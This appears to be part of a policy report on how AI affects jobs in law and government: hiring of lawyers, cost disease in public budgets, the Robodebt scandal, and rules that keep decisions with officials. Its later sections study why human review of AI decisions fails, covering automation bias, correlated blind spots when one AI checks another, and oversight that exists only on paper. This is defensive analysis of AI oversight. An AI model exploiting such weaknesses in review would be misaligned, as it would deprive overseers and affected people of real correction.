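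The evidence that AI is reducing the hiring of new lawyers is weaker than the headlines suggest. LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026) cites firms such as Cooley, which is recruiting for 14 technology posts. NALP, the American association that tracks law graduates, reports in *Strong Entry-Level Legal Employment Persists* (2026) that firms with more than 500 lawyers hired about 540 fewer graduates from the class of 2025 than from the class before, a drop of 7.5 per cent. But the class was 7.0 per cent smaller, so a graduate's chance of joining such a firm stayed at about 18 per cent. Large firms also pick most of their recruits from student internships, well before graduation, so many of these decisions predate current AI systems. The share of graduates in jobs that need a bar licence reached a record 84.6 per cent.

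Paralegals, who do research and prepare documents under a lawyer's supervision, have less protection from licensing. In Britain, advertised paralegal vacancies have fallen by more than 60 per cent since 2023 while the number of solicitors has grown, according to The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026), although vacancies fell across the British economy too. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected only 600 more paralegal jobs between 2024 and 2034, on a base of 376,200 (*Paralegals and Legal Assistants*), and 35,900 more jobs for lawyers, a rise of 4 per cent (*Lawyers*). According to the Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, its forecasters adjust for AI in legal services, but only where the evidence is convincing.

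### Whose pay rises when AI does part of the job

Autor and Thompson explain in *Beyond Job Displacement* why the same technology can raise pay in one job and lower it in another. Every job mixes expert tasks, which take special knowledge, with tasks that most people could do. Pay rises when machines take the easy tasks, because the remaining work is more demanding and fewer people qualify. Pay falls when machines take the expert tasks, because more people can do the remaining work and they move into the job.

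An occupation's total pay can fall even when the wages of its remaining workers rise. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work that computers could do, but their jobs changed in opposite ways over about four decades. Software took over filing and arithmetic from accounting clerks and left them the difficult reconciliations. Their wages rose by 39 per cent and their numbers fell by 32 per cent, so as a group they earned about 5 per cent less than before. Inventory clerks lost the tracking and pricing and kept the counting and shelf-stacking. Their wages fell by 13 per cent and their numbers rose by 175 per cent, so as a group they earned about 2.4 times as much.

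Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 per cent. They measured expertise indirectly, by how specialised the words in task descriptions were, and they studied a period when machines could not draft contracts.

Finding precedents and writing a first draft is routine for a partner, but it is most of the expertise a new associate has to offer. Autor and Thompson's account therefore suggests that AI will raise partners' pay and lower new associates' pay. But pay falls in their account because newcomers enter the occupation, and a person without a licence can't become a lawyer, however much AI could help. If the new tier of legal providers spreads, lawyers' pay will be more exposed to competition from newcomers.

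Official pay figures fit this loosely, though one year's change is weak evidence. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the median pay of American lawyers rose by 5.6 per cent, to $159,670, while that of paralegals rose by 3.1 per cent, to $62,890, almost exactly as fast as the median for all occupations, according to the BLS lawyers profile and other BLS data. Thomson Reuters' *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026) points the other way for now, since the hours of associates and non-equity partners grew while those of equity partners slipped. Equity partners may prefer to delegate the extra work because associates and non-equity partners bring in well over what they cost.

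Autor and Thompson worry about where experienced lawyers will come from if firms stop training beginners. They expect other arrangements, such as clerkships and apprenticeships, to fill the gap if expertise stays valuable enough. It won't if AI later takes over the senior work too.

### Whether cheaper law means more lawyers

Unmet need seems to give strong support to the premise that demand for legal help will last. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans got too little legal help or none with 92 per cent of their serious civil legal problems.

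Much of the price of ordinary legal help covers non-legal work. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, cites a 2017 survey in which lawyers at small firms charged $260 an hour but collected payment for only 1.6 hours of an eight-hour day, or $416. They spent most of the rest of the day finding clients, doing administration and chasing bills. If AI handled this work and each lawyer could sell six hours a day, they could earn the same income by charging about $69 an hour. If clients responded to prices as strongly as buyers did in the industries Nordhaus studied, they would buy about 2.5 times as many hours. But each lawyer would be selling 3.75 times as many hours, so a third of lawyers would no longer be needed. If clients responded twice as strongly, the country would need about 70 per cent more lawyers.

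I would not bet on the stronger response.

The people with the most unmet legal need can rarely pay even $69 an hour, and a lawyer may cost a defendant in a debt case more than the debt itself. A free AI tool would serve many of these people without taking any more of lawyers' time.

Companies can pay for lawyers, and competition between the two sides creates more legal work. The outcome of a lawsuit or negotiation often depends on having better lawyers than the opponent, so when both sides become more productive, both produce more. Digital search could have made it cheaper to review documents before a trial, but lawyers used the large volume of digital files to burden their opponents. Among Fortune 200 companies, average yearly litigation costs in large cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 pages between 1996 and 2016.

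Those contests employed lawyers because lawyers had to read what the other side sent. If AI does the reading as well as the writing, the next contest may use compute instead of billable hours. Curl and colleagues reply that people will still want to understand the contracts they sign and to have a person decide their cases. On their account, clients, their closest advisers and judges would work most of the remaining hours.

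### A small-claims court where AI drafts every judgment

Suppose a court hears 10,000 small claims a year. A judge spends 45 minutes on each and has 1,500 hours a year for cases, so the court needs five judges. Now suppose AI drafts every judgment, and a judge reads and signs each one. Cheaper filing will probably bring more claims too. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel roughly estimates that AI will multiply litigation two to five times. The table shows how many judges the court would need.

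| Judge's time per claim | Same number of claims | Twice as many | Five times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 15 minutes | 1.7 | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| 6 minutes | 0.7 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 minute | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

At six minutes a claim, even a fivefold increase leaves the court with fewer judges than it has now.

Licensing does not help judges in small-claims courts, where most people represent themselves and California generally keeps lawyers out of the hearing. Liability does not help either, because American judges are immune from damages suits over their rulings. A judge who signs a bad draft does not face the liability risk that makes lawyers check drafts. A losing party may be able to appeal, but in California a plaintiff who loses a small claim cannot.

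A signature satisfies the requirement for a human judge, whether the judge spends one minute on the case or fifteen. The requirement could therefore preserve the post without giving the judge enough time to notice mistakes. A right to be heard in person would protect the work better, because a hearing takes about as long as the parties need to speak, whatever software the court has. If each claim were guaranteed a fifteen-minute hearing, the court would need more judges than today once claims had more than tripled.

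Arbel calculates that moving all civil legal aid money, about $2.7 billion, to the $9.4 billion federal court system would add at most 30 per cent to the courts' capacity, which would probably need to double.

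## Government: public services, budgets and official decisions

Courts, schools, hospitals and the police have to ask for money every year, and cost disease began as a theory about such budgets. Baumol wanted to explain why American cities were always short of money in the 1960s. Reforming mayors took office expecting to find waste and corruption, but cutting waste could not close their deficits. Baumol argued that cities spend most of their money on work that is hard to speed up, with the largest share going to education and much of the rest to policing, hospitals, social services and inspections. Computers were already helping with medicine and traffic planning, but he saw no substitute for a doctor's personal attention or a police patrol in a dangerous neighbourhood. He thought nobody was to blame for the rising costs, because even an unchanged service would cost more each year as wages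 rose elsewhere.

Cities also had trouble raising the money. When a city got worse, families who could afford to move left for the suburbs, which reduced tax revenue and made the city worse still. Raising tax rates risked driving out more of them. Baumol concluded that cities could not solve the problem on their own and would need federal money.

Baumol based his list of stagnant services on what machines could do in 1967. Writing police reports and processing the many forms that social services departments handle no longer seem stagnant, though police patrols still do.

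### Voters in place of prices

In a market, cost disease raises prices, so people buy less. Parents of state school pupils pay no fees, so they have no reason to want less schooling when teachers become more expensive. Voters and the ministers who write budgets decide how much schooling the state provides.

Governments can respond to rising costs in three ways. They can raise taxes, let the service fall behind what people want, or hold down the pay of the people who provide it. Raising taxes keeps the ratio of the service's output to other output steady, and Baumol's model moves the most workers into the stagnant sector in this case. Letting the service fall behind means larger classes and longer queues, and it can happen in a single budget.

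Governments can hold down pay because they are the main employer of teachers, police officers and many other staff. Underpaid staff would normally leave for better jobs eventually, but if AI reduces hiring elsewhere, governments could keep their pay low for much longer.

### A model of AI and European budgets

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to quantify this. It divides an economy into a private sector and a public-service sector, which covers public administration, defence, education, health and social work. In the European Union, public services make up 18.3 per cent of value added, a measure of output close to GDP.

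Each sector's output needs many tasks, and machines can do only some of them. Call the share that machines can do I, the cost of having a machine do one task m, and the wage W. Each task takes an equal part of the sector's spending, whatever its price, so the cost of one unit of output is

m^I · W^(1−I)

and the human cost share is 1−I. From the EU's national accounts for 2023, the economists estimate that machines do about 54 per cent of private-sector tasks and 22 per cent of public-service tasks. The human cost shares are therefore 46 and 78 per cent. They assume that a machine starts out 20 per cent cheaper than a person at any task it can do.

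AI raises I. In the benchmark scenario, machines take over another 5 per cent of all tasks in the private sector and another 2.5 per cent in public services. Private firms' costs fall, and because firms can rent as many machines as they like at a fixed price, they compete for workers until wages have risen by 2.8 per cent. Public services have to pay the higher wage too, which adds about 2.1 per cent to their unit cost. Their own automation takes off about 0.6 per cent, so the cost rises by 1.5 per cent, a modest instance of Baumol's mechanism.

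The effect on the budget depends on how much service the government provides. Bastani and colleagues compare two rules for setting that amount. Under fixed provision, the number of school places, hospital treatments and hours of care stays the same. Under demand-responsive provision, the government supplies what households would choose to buy if they paid the real cost. The second rule depends on the elasticity of substitution between public services and private goods, which they set at 0.67 based on estimates for 17 European countries. Because this elasticity is below one, spending shifts toward public services when they become more expensive.

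The table shows the change in the budget deficit, before interest payments, in percentage points of value added. Tax rates stay the same throughout.

| Extra tasks done by machines (private, public) | Output growth if services follow demand | Deficit if services follow demand | Part due to cost disease | Part due to the tax base | Deficit if services are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 0% | 11.0% | +0.83 | 0.12 | 0.70 | −1.29 |
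| 5%, 2.5% (benchmark) | 12.3% | +0.87 | 0.09 | 0.79 | −1.54 |
| 5%, 5% | 13.5% | +0.92 | 0.05 | 0.87 | −1.78 |
| 10%, 5% | 28.0% | +1.77 | 0.20 | 1.57 | −3.11 |
| 10%, 10% | 31.2% | +1.85 | 0.12 | 1.73 | −3.55 |

In the benchmark, the economy grows by 12 per cent, but if services keep up with demand, the deficit still widens by almost a point of GDP. That is about two-thirds of the 1.2 points that the EU expects population ageing to add to public spending between 2022 and 2070. If services stay fixed, the deficit shrinks by a point and a half, but schools and hospitals provide only what they did before while private consumption grows by 17 per cent.

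### Why most of the pressure comes from taxes

Cost disease accounts for less than a tenth of a point in the benchmark. Nearly all the rest comes from how European countries tax income. On average, they tax labour income at 37.0 per cent and capital income at 19.6 per cent.

Before the automation, workers receive 51.9 of every 100 euros of value added and the owners of capital 48.1, and the two taxes together raise 28.6 euros. Afterwards workers receive 47.4 and owners 52.6, and the same tax rates raise 27.8 euros. Total receipts from the two taxes still rise by about 9.5 per cent because the economy has grown. But spending on public services rises by about 13 per cent, since the quantity rises by 11.3 per cent and each unit costs 1.5 per cent more.

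Oddly, the table also shows that automating public services faster makes the deficit worse when services follow demand. Automation makes the services cheaper, but it also makes the country richer, so people want more services. All the extra income goes to capital, which is taxed at the lower rate. The deficit widens even in scenarios where public services automate faster than private firms.

AI that helps officials without replacing them has the opposite effect. If a teacher prepares lessons more quickly or a doctor reaches a diagnosis sooner, public services become cheaper and no income moves from wages to capital, so the deficit falls under both rules. This gives finance ministries a reason to prefer such tools. But a department that has to stay within its own budget counts only the wages it saves by replacing a clerk with software, and has no reason to count the income tax that the Treasury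 loses.

### What this means for paying officials

By this account, the pay of human officials will not bankrupt the state. Under a middle course between the two rules, public services grow by 7.3 per cent in the benchmark and the deficit doesn't change. The harder problem is that governments pay officials largely out of taxes on other people's wages.

Governments could close the benchmark gap by raising the tax rate on capital from 19.6 to about 21.3 per cent, if owners didn't respond. But they might, much as Baumol's wealthier families left the city, and the danger is greater when the owners live abroad. If foreign investors finance all the new machines and Europe taxes only its own residents' capital income, the deficit rises by 2.9 points whether services follow demand or stay fixed. If governments tax that income where the machines are used, the deficit rises by 0.8 points when services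 follow demand and 0.2 when they stay fixed. Europe rents much of its AI from American companies, so where it taxes capital income matters far more than how quickly nurses' pay rises.

The effect also varies by country, from 0.41 points in Luxembourg, where the two tax rates differ by about 7 points, to 1.43 in Slovakia, where they differ by 29.

Pensions and other cash benefits, which amount to 17.6 per cent of value added in the EU, could pay for much of this by growing more slowly than the economy. In the benchmark, their share falls by about 2.0 points if they rise only with prices and by 1.5 points if they rise with wages. Either fall would more than cover the gap. Pensioners' incomes would then fall behind the average, and the savings would let funding for schools and hospitals keep up with it.

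The benchmark, a five-point fall in labour's share, is a mild scenario for highly capable AI. Labour's share of corporate income fell by about that much worldwide between 1975 and 2012. In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled for the United States, the labour share falls by 15 points by 2030. A fall that large would cost the EU about 2.6 points of value added at its present tax rates. Bastani and colleagues also assume full employment and an unlimited supply of machines. When they hold the stock of machines fixed, wages drop by 9 to 10 per cent, which hurts the people optimists expected to benefit. The deficit then widens by only about half a point, because public servants cost less to employ.

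### Robodebt

A government short of revenue looks for savings, and an obvious place to find them is among the people who check individual cases by hand. Australia sought such savings in 2015 through a budget measure meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The press later called the measure Robodebt.

The Department of Human Services already compared the income that benefit recipients had declared with what their employers had told the tax office. This turned up about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman. Staff investigated only the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest, because checking them all by hand would have cost too much.

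An investigator would ask the person for payslips and, if none came, use legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. These records mattered because Australian benefits depend on fortnightly income, while the tax office had yearly totals. According to Meers, Durvasula and colleagues in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, the department's guidelines let staff spread a yearly total evenly across the fortnights only after they had tried everything else.

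The new system routinely used averaging, which had been a last resort. It automatically sent about 20,000 letters a week and left people to find their old payslips themselves. If they didn't, it spread the annual income their employer had reported evenly across the year. Suppose a casual worker earned 26,000 dollars in the first six months of a year and then claimed benefits. Averaging puts 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, so the worker appears to have hidden 1,000 dollars a fortnight while on benefits and to owe a debt. Some cases went back six financial years. Nobody had told people to keep their payslips for that long, and many former claimants never received the first letter.

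Because the department stopped searching for payroll records, it could plan 783,000 interventions in 2016–17, about 39 times as many as its investigators had managed. In a 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised the letters, website and helpline, but accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. The scheme continued until November 2019, and the Federal Court ruled it unlawful that year.

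By then the department had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations* reports that it had wrongly collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people. Some victims went without food, and some died by suicide. In June 2026 a judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the value of the debts.

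IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a royal commission's 2023 conclusion that taking people out of the Robodebt process was "a key factor in the harm it did". That is true but incomplete. For a year before the software was ready, staff applied the same approach by hand to 100,000 cases, following a rule that made them skip the part of the job that protected claimants. The commission also found that senior officials had known of legal problems and kept quiet.

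Proper investigation was affordable. The average debt was roughly A$4,000, so if an investigator costs A$500 a day and each case takes a day, the check would have cost about an eighth of the sum in dispute. The real problem was that checking would have shown that many of the debts did not exist, which would have removed much of the promised saving.

Robodebt applied fixed rules and involved no AI in today's sense. A current system could read payslips in any format, write to the employer and notice that the worker had changed jobs in June, so the scheme is poor evidence about how well AI would judge such cases. It is much better evidence about demand for human work, because the investigators' productivity was stagnant and their work was expensive, as cost disease predicts, and the department responded by doing without it.

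Demand for human staff then returned through politics. The government that took office in 2022 said it had created thousands of permanent public service posts to put "the 'human' back into human services". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended more face-to-face help for vulnerable people, more social workers, a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. Private services rarely restore staff after a scandal on this scale, because their customers have usually gone elsewhere.

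### Rules that keep decisions with officials

Australia still has no such framework, and its existing safeguards depend on how Parliament writes laws. According to the *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal legislation, a computer system may make an administrative decision only if an Act expressly allows it. OPC's *Automated decision making* (2025) adds that Senate committees look closely at any bill that would automate decisions involving discretion or judgement, such as whether someone is a fit and proper person, whether they have made reasonable efforts, or whether a step is in the public interest. These safeguards do not reserve any decision for a person, because a majority in Parliament can automate any decision by passing an Act that expressly allows it.

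In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill under which people would be told when a computer had determined an outcome, and officials would have the power to override it. The bill would cover aged care funding, disability support and unemployment payments. Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) says the government is unlikely to back it because the Attorney-General is working on her own framework. In *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026), Chaney argues that the new assessment tools in aged care and disability services already leave staff little room to override them. She is campaigning for the bill, so her description may be the least favourable available, but the government's decision to write new rules suggests that it also sees a gap.

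Since 2017, Germany's general law on administrative procedure has allowed a machine to issue an official decision by itself only where a statute permits it and the case leaves no room for discretion or judgement. A tax office can therefore automate a simple assessment, but a welfare office can't automate a finding that someone failed to look hard enough for work.

The United States has tried a narrower rule. In January 2026 Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, began a pilot in six states in which private companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse payment. Requiring a human only for refusals has little downside, since most people don't object to an automated approval. But the companies earn a share of the money they save Medicare, so the clinician's employer gains from each refusal.

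In a well-known experiment with AI in public office, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a system called Diella in September 2025 as a minister in charge of public procurement. He promised that tenders would be free of corruption. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the system. Legal power over tenders therefore stayed with a person, and if Diella did take over decisions a human minister would have made, those decisions came more directly under Rama's control.

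### Which tasks of government are human by definition

Voting is the most secure human role in government. An election's result binds people because they took part in it. A program might predict everyone's vote correctly from their writing, but adding up those predictions would only give a forecast. The case for human voting doesn't depend on people's skill, so better machines don't weaken it. Voting is unpaid, however, so it creates no jobs.

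Only part of lawmaking has to be done by people. In a democracy, voters must be able to remove whoever passes the laws, which rules out a machine. The number of legislators has little to do with cost or demand. The American House of Representatives has had 435 seats for over a century, while the population has more than tripled. Most of the jobs are in the work before the vote, such as drafting, costing and reading the public's comments. People do that work out of habit and because software used to be bad at it. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would use AI to help write and amend its laws.

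Inspection, which Baumol listed among the stagnant services, is still done by people mostly because of cost. A sensor can record the temperature of a restaurant's fridge every minute, while an inspector sees it once a year, but someone still has to open the cupboards and look behind the cooker. If an inspector visits 300 restaurants a year, and sensor data and AI can pick out the 60 that need a visit, one inspector can cover 1,500. Each visit takes as long as before and costs more each year as wages rise, but four-fifths of the inspectors are no longer needed. An officer has the power to enter a kitchen or close it down only because a statute grants it.

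Computers have checked benefit claimants' ages and addresses for decades, which takes no judgement. Deciding whether someone made reasonable efforts to find a job does take judgement, and the usual argument for leaving it to an official was that software could only apply fixed criteria. That was true of Australia's Robodebt scheme, but highly capable AI can weigh a sick child, a cancelled bus route and a badly worded letter together.

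A different argument still holds, which is that a person who loses their income is entitled to put their case to someone who can change the result. Suppose an agency decides a million claims a year and refuses a tenth of them. If each official works 1,500 hours a year, giving every claimant half an hour with an official would take about 333 officials, while giving it only to those refused would take about 33. Doubling the pay of those 33 would barely affect the agency's budget, so cost is no reason to abolish their posts. But a low cost doesn't guarantee that the agency will keep them, and claimants will get their half-hour only if the law entitles them to it.

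## Whether a human job is also a human check on AI

Half an hour with an official protects a claimant only if the official can change the result. Human jobs alone are therefore not enough to support the premise about oversight.

Working for an institution that uses AI, taking part in one of its decisions, and being able to change that decision are different things. Cost disease is directly relevant only to employment. Taking part can mean very little, as when a judge signs an AI draft after reading it for a minute. To change the outcome, a person needs time to study the case, information that doesn't come from the AI, the authority to overrule it, and some confidence that overruling it won't end their career.

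The law often requires only that a person take part in a decision. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the different ways of involving people in AI systems, notes that an official who approves whatever the software proposes can satisfy that wording without providing meaningful oversight. Someone who monitors a running system and steps in when it goes wrong may protect people better, even without taking part in individual decisions.

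### Why review gets dearer

Reviewing is stagnant work, because a person takes about as long to read a case file this year as last year. Suppose an agency uses AI to decide 10,000 cases a year, and officials spend half an hour reviewing each one, or 5,000 hours in total. AI then makes decisions so cheap that the agency takes on 100,000 cases and raises reviewer hours by 20 per cent, to 6,000. Officials can now either spend half an hour on each of 12,000 cases, which cuts coverage from 100 to 12 per cent, or spend 3.6 minutes on every case. Either way, the agency employs more reviewers than before, so the human role would appear to have grown if measured by headcount.

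Prices push the agency in this direction. Suppose a review costs $20 at first and the AI's work on the case costs $10. If reviewers' pay rises by 3 per cent a year while the cost of the AI's work falls by 20 per cent a year, then after ten years a review costs about $27 and the AI's work about $1. Review's share of the cost of a case rises from two-thirds to 96 per cent. Under cost disease, this shift in spending would normally be good for reviewers, but it also means the agency could save nearly the whole cost of a case by skipping the review.

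Human review is easier to cut than other stagnant services. Parents notice when a school loses teachers, but an agency that loses reviewers still sends out the same letters, and sends them faster. The people a review protects mostly don't know whether it happened, and they don't pay for it, so the assumption that demand will last is weaker for review than for nursing or teaching.

### Stretching the same reviewers

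An agency in this position can check a random sample, review only the cases that software flags, have a second AI check the first, or limit the number of cases. To compare these options, suppose the AI gets 1 per cent of decisions wrong and officials spot every error when they spend half an hour reviewing a case.

| Response | Cases decided | Errors corrected | Errors left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
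| Review a random 12 per cent | 100,000 | 120 | 880 |
| Review the 12 per cent that software flags, if these include 80 per cent of the errors | 100,000 | 800 | 200 |
| A second AI checks everything and catches 90 per cent of errors | 100,000 | 900 | 100 |
| The same, but half the errors come from a blind spot that both AIs share | 100,000 | 450 | 550 |
| Decide only as many cases as officials can review | 12,000 | 120 | 0 |

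Random sampling catches few of a system's errors, but it is a very good way to measure how often the system fails. Checking 1,000 cases would measure the agency's 1 per cent error rate to within about 0.6 of a point. Utah's acne pilot will end with this sort of check if it reaches its last stage. An individual reviewer can't see an error rate. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, reports that the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen those alerts one patient at a time, and nobody had recognised how poor they were.

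The best trial evidence is for flagging. In a Swedish trial, breast screening found more cancers when software decided which scans needed a second reader. But reviewers may relax when the software raises no flag. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. The study was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

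Using AI to review AI removes the stagnant step, human review, and looks best in the table until both systems miss the same error. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, warn that this shortcut creates false confidence because the systems can share blind spots. An agency could choose a checker from a different developer, but it would still need people to check a random sample to learn how much the two systems' mistakes overlap. Such sampling therefore stays useful even when AI does most of the checking.

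Limiting volume lets staff review every decision but leaves 88,000 cases undecided. Robodebt instead multiplied its interventions and dropped the investigation. A limit makes most sense for decisions that hurt the person concerned. If a tenth of the 100,000 decisions are refusals, reviewing every refusal takes 5,000 hours, and the agency already has 6,000. It can therefore give a full review to everyone who loses money while covering only 12 per cent of decisions overall, as long as the rules direct reviewers to the refusals.

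### How well people review AI's advice

The table also assumes perfect reviewers. People tend to follow automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. Sánchez reviews an experiment in which this bias was severe. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

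If the agency's officials did as badly as the inexperienced radiologists, reviewing every case would correct only a fifth of the errors. Perfect reviewers could correct as many by checking a fifth of the cases. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, since no patient was at risk and real products make errors less often than 12 times in 40. Rarer errors would do less harm, but they may also make reviewers less watchful.

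The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they thought well of AI. Training may not be enough to prevent such mistakes. In another trial that Sánchez describes, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

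The evidence is more mixed than these cases suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online gig workers, who had no stake in the answer and earned more by finishing quickly. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing tasks from their own field. Some studies found the bias in experts on familiar tasks, but the evidence was much weaker. These results are more encouraging for nurses and caseworkers who have time to think than for people who approve a file every few minutes.

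Reviewers can also fail by rejecting good advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment that the European Commission's research centre ran in 2023 with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, twelve times over, and was paid according to how well one of the chosen applicants had done on a test task. Some chose alone, while others saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

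The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Without AI advice, they slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. They didn't follow either system closely. Even when the AI graded an applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, because the professionals overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy design team, concluded from the study that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

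Telling good advice from bad may get harder as AI improves. In a trial that Sánchez cites, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases, half of them with GPT-4 and half without. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without, a difference that chance could explain, while GPT-4 on its own scored 92. The trial didn't measure why the doctors gained so little from GPT-4. One untested explanation is that they couldn't tell when to trust it, because checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the gap between AI and doctors has probably widened since.

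Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. In four Polish centres, 19 experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before their centres adopted it, and in 22.4 per cent of those done without it in the three months afterwards. Different patients or the season might explain some of the drop, but it suggests a problem for Imas's doctor, who keeps the job of explaining diagnoses made by a machine. Patients might keep paying for that doctor for decades while the doctor gets steadily worse at noticing wrong diagnoses.

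### Green's objection to oversight rules

If people are unreliable reviewers, a law that depends on them may do harm as well as fail. Green (2021) argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, based on 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies require.

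The harm comes from false reassurance, because a government that doubts whether an algorithm is accurate or fair can adopt it anyway on the ground that an official has the last word. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, since a score can't improve sentencing without changing some sentences.

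Having a person check an AI system can also shift blame onto that person. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. In Green's view, the people who chose to use such a system were more responsible than the detective who trusted it.

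Green proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that any human oversight they propose works. The public would then review and approve the justification. Under this process, some algorithms would never be used, even with a human reviewer.

The usual reply is that oversight can be done better. Green accepts that this is an open question, and mentions experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm after committing to a preliminary judgement of their own. But a reviewer who has to decide the case before seeing the AI's answer does the whole job again, which takes the full half-hour. Green also cites a study of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen reports of child abuse overrode many of a predictive tool's errors, which fits the finding that experts do better on their own work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026)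 offers a framework for designing oversight around the task, its risks and how much of it the AI does alone. One of its examples is software that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100 without human help, and could score some applicants lower than they deserve.

These replies weaken Green's claim that better training and design can't fully solve the problem, but they don't weaken the criticism of untested oversight. An agency can hardly know whether its reviewers are a safeguard until it measures what they catch.

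### What Article 14 requires

The oversight requirements in Article 14 of the EU AI Act are at least the right ones. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a legal paper on penalties for failed oversight, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Their presence alone doesn't satisfy the law. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give this task to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

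These duties are not yet in force. Amendments published in July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI under Annex I, which covers regulated products, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives a date of August 2028. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until the duties apply, only contracts can settle whether a human fallback is real. In 2025 the Commission also withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to deal with evidence about AI in civil lawsuits.

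Proving a breach will be difficult even after the fact. To show that an overseer deferred too much to the AI, a court would need to know what an unbiased overseer would have decided. In hiring, the software's maker and the employer may define fairness differently, so there may be no agreed answer to compare the decision with. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now.

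*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that regulators' tests will range from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works in a given setting. Experiments take expertise, but a basic one takes little time. If the agency with 6,000 reviewer hours planted 200 known errors a year among the files, its officials would spend 100 hours reviewing them, and the agency would learn what share they catch.

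Article 14 sets no minimum time per case, so a few trained people with good monitoring tools might satisfy it for a system that decides 100,000 cases. It could therefore protect oversight but very few jobs.

### Verification as well-paid work

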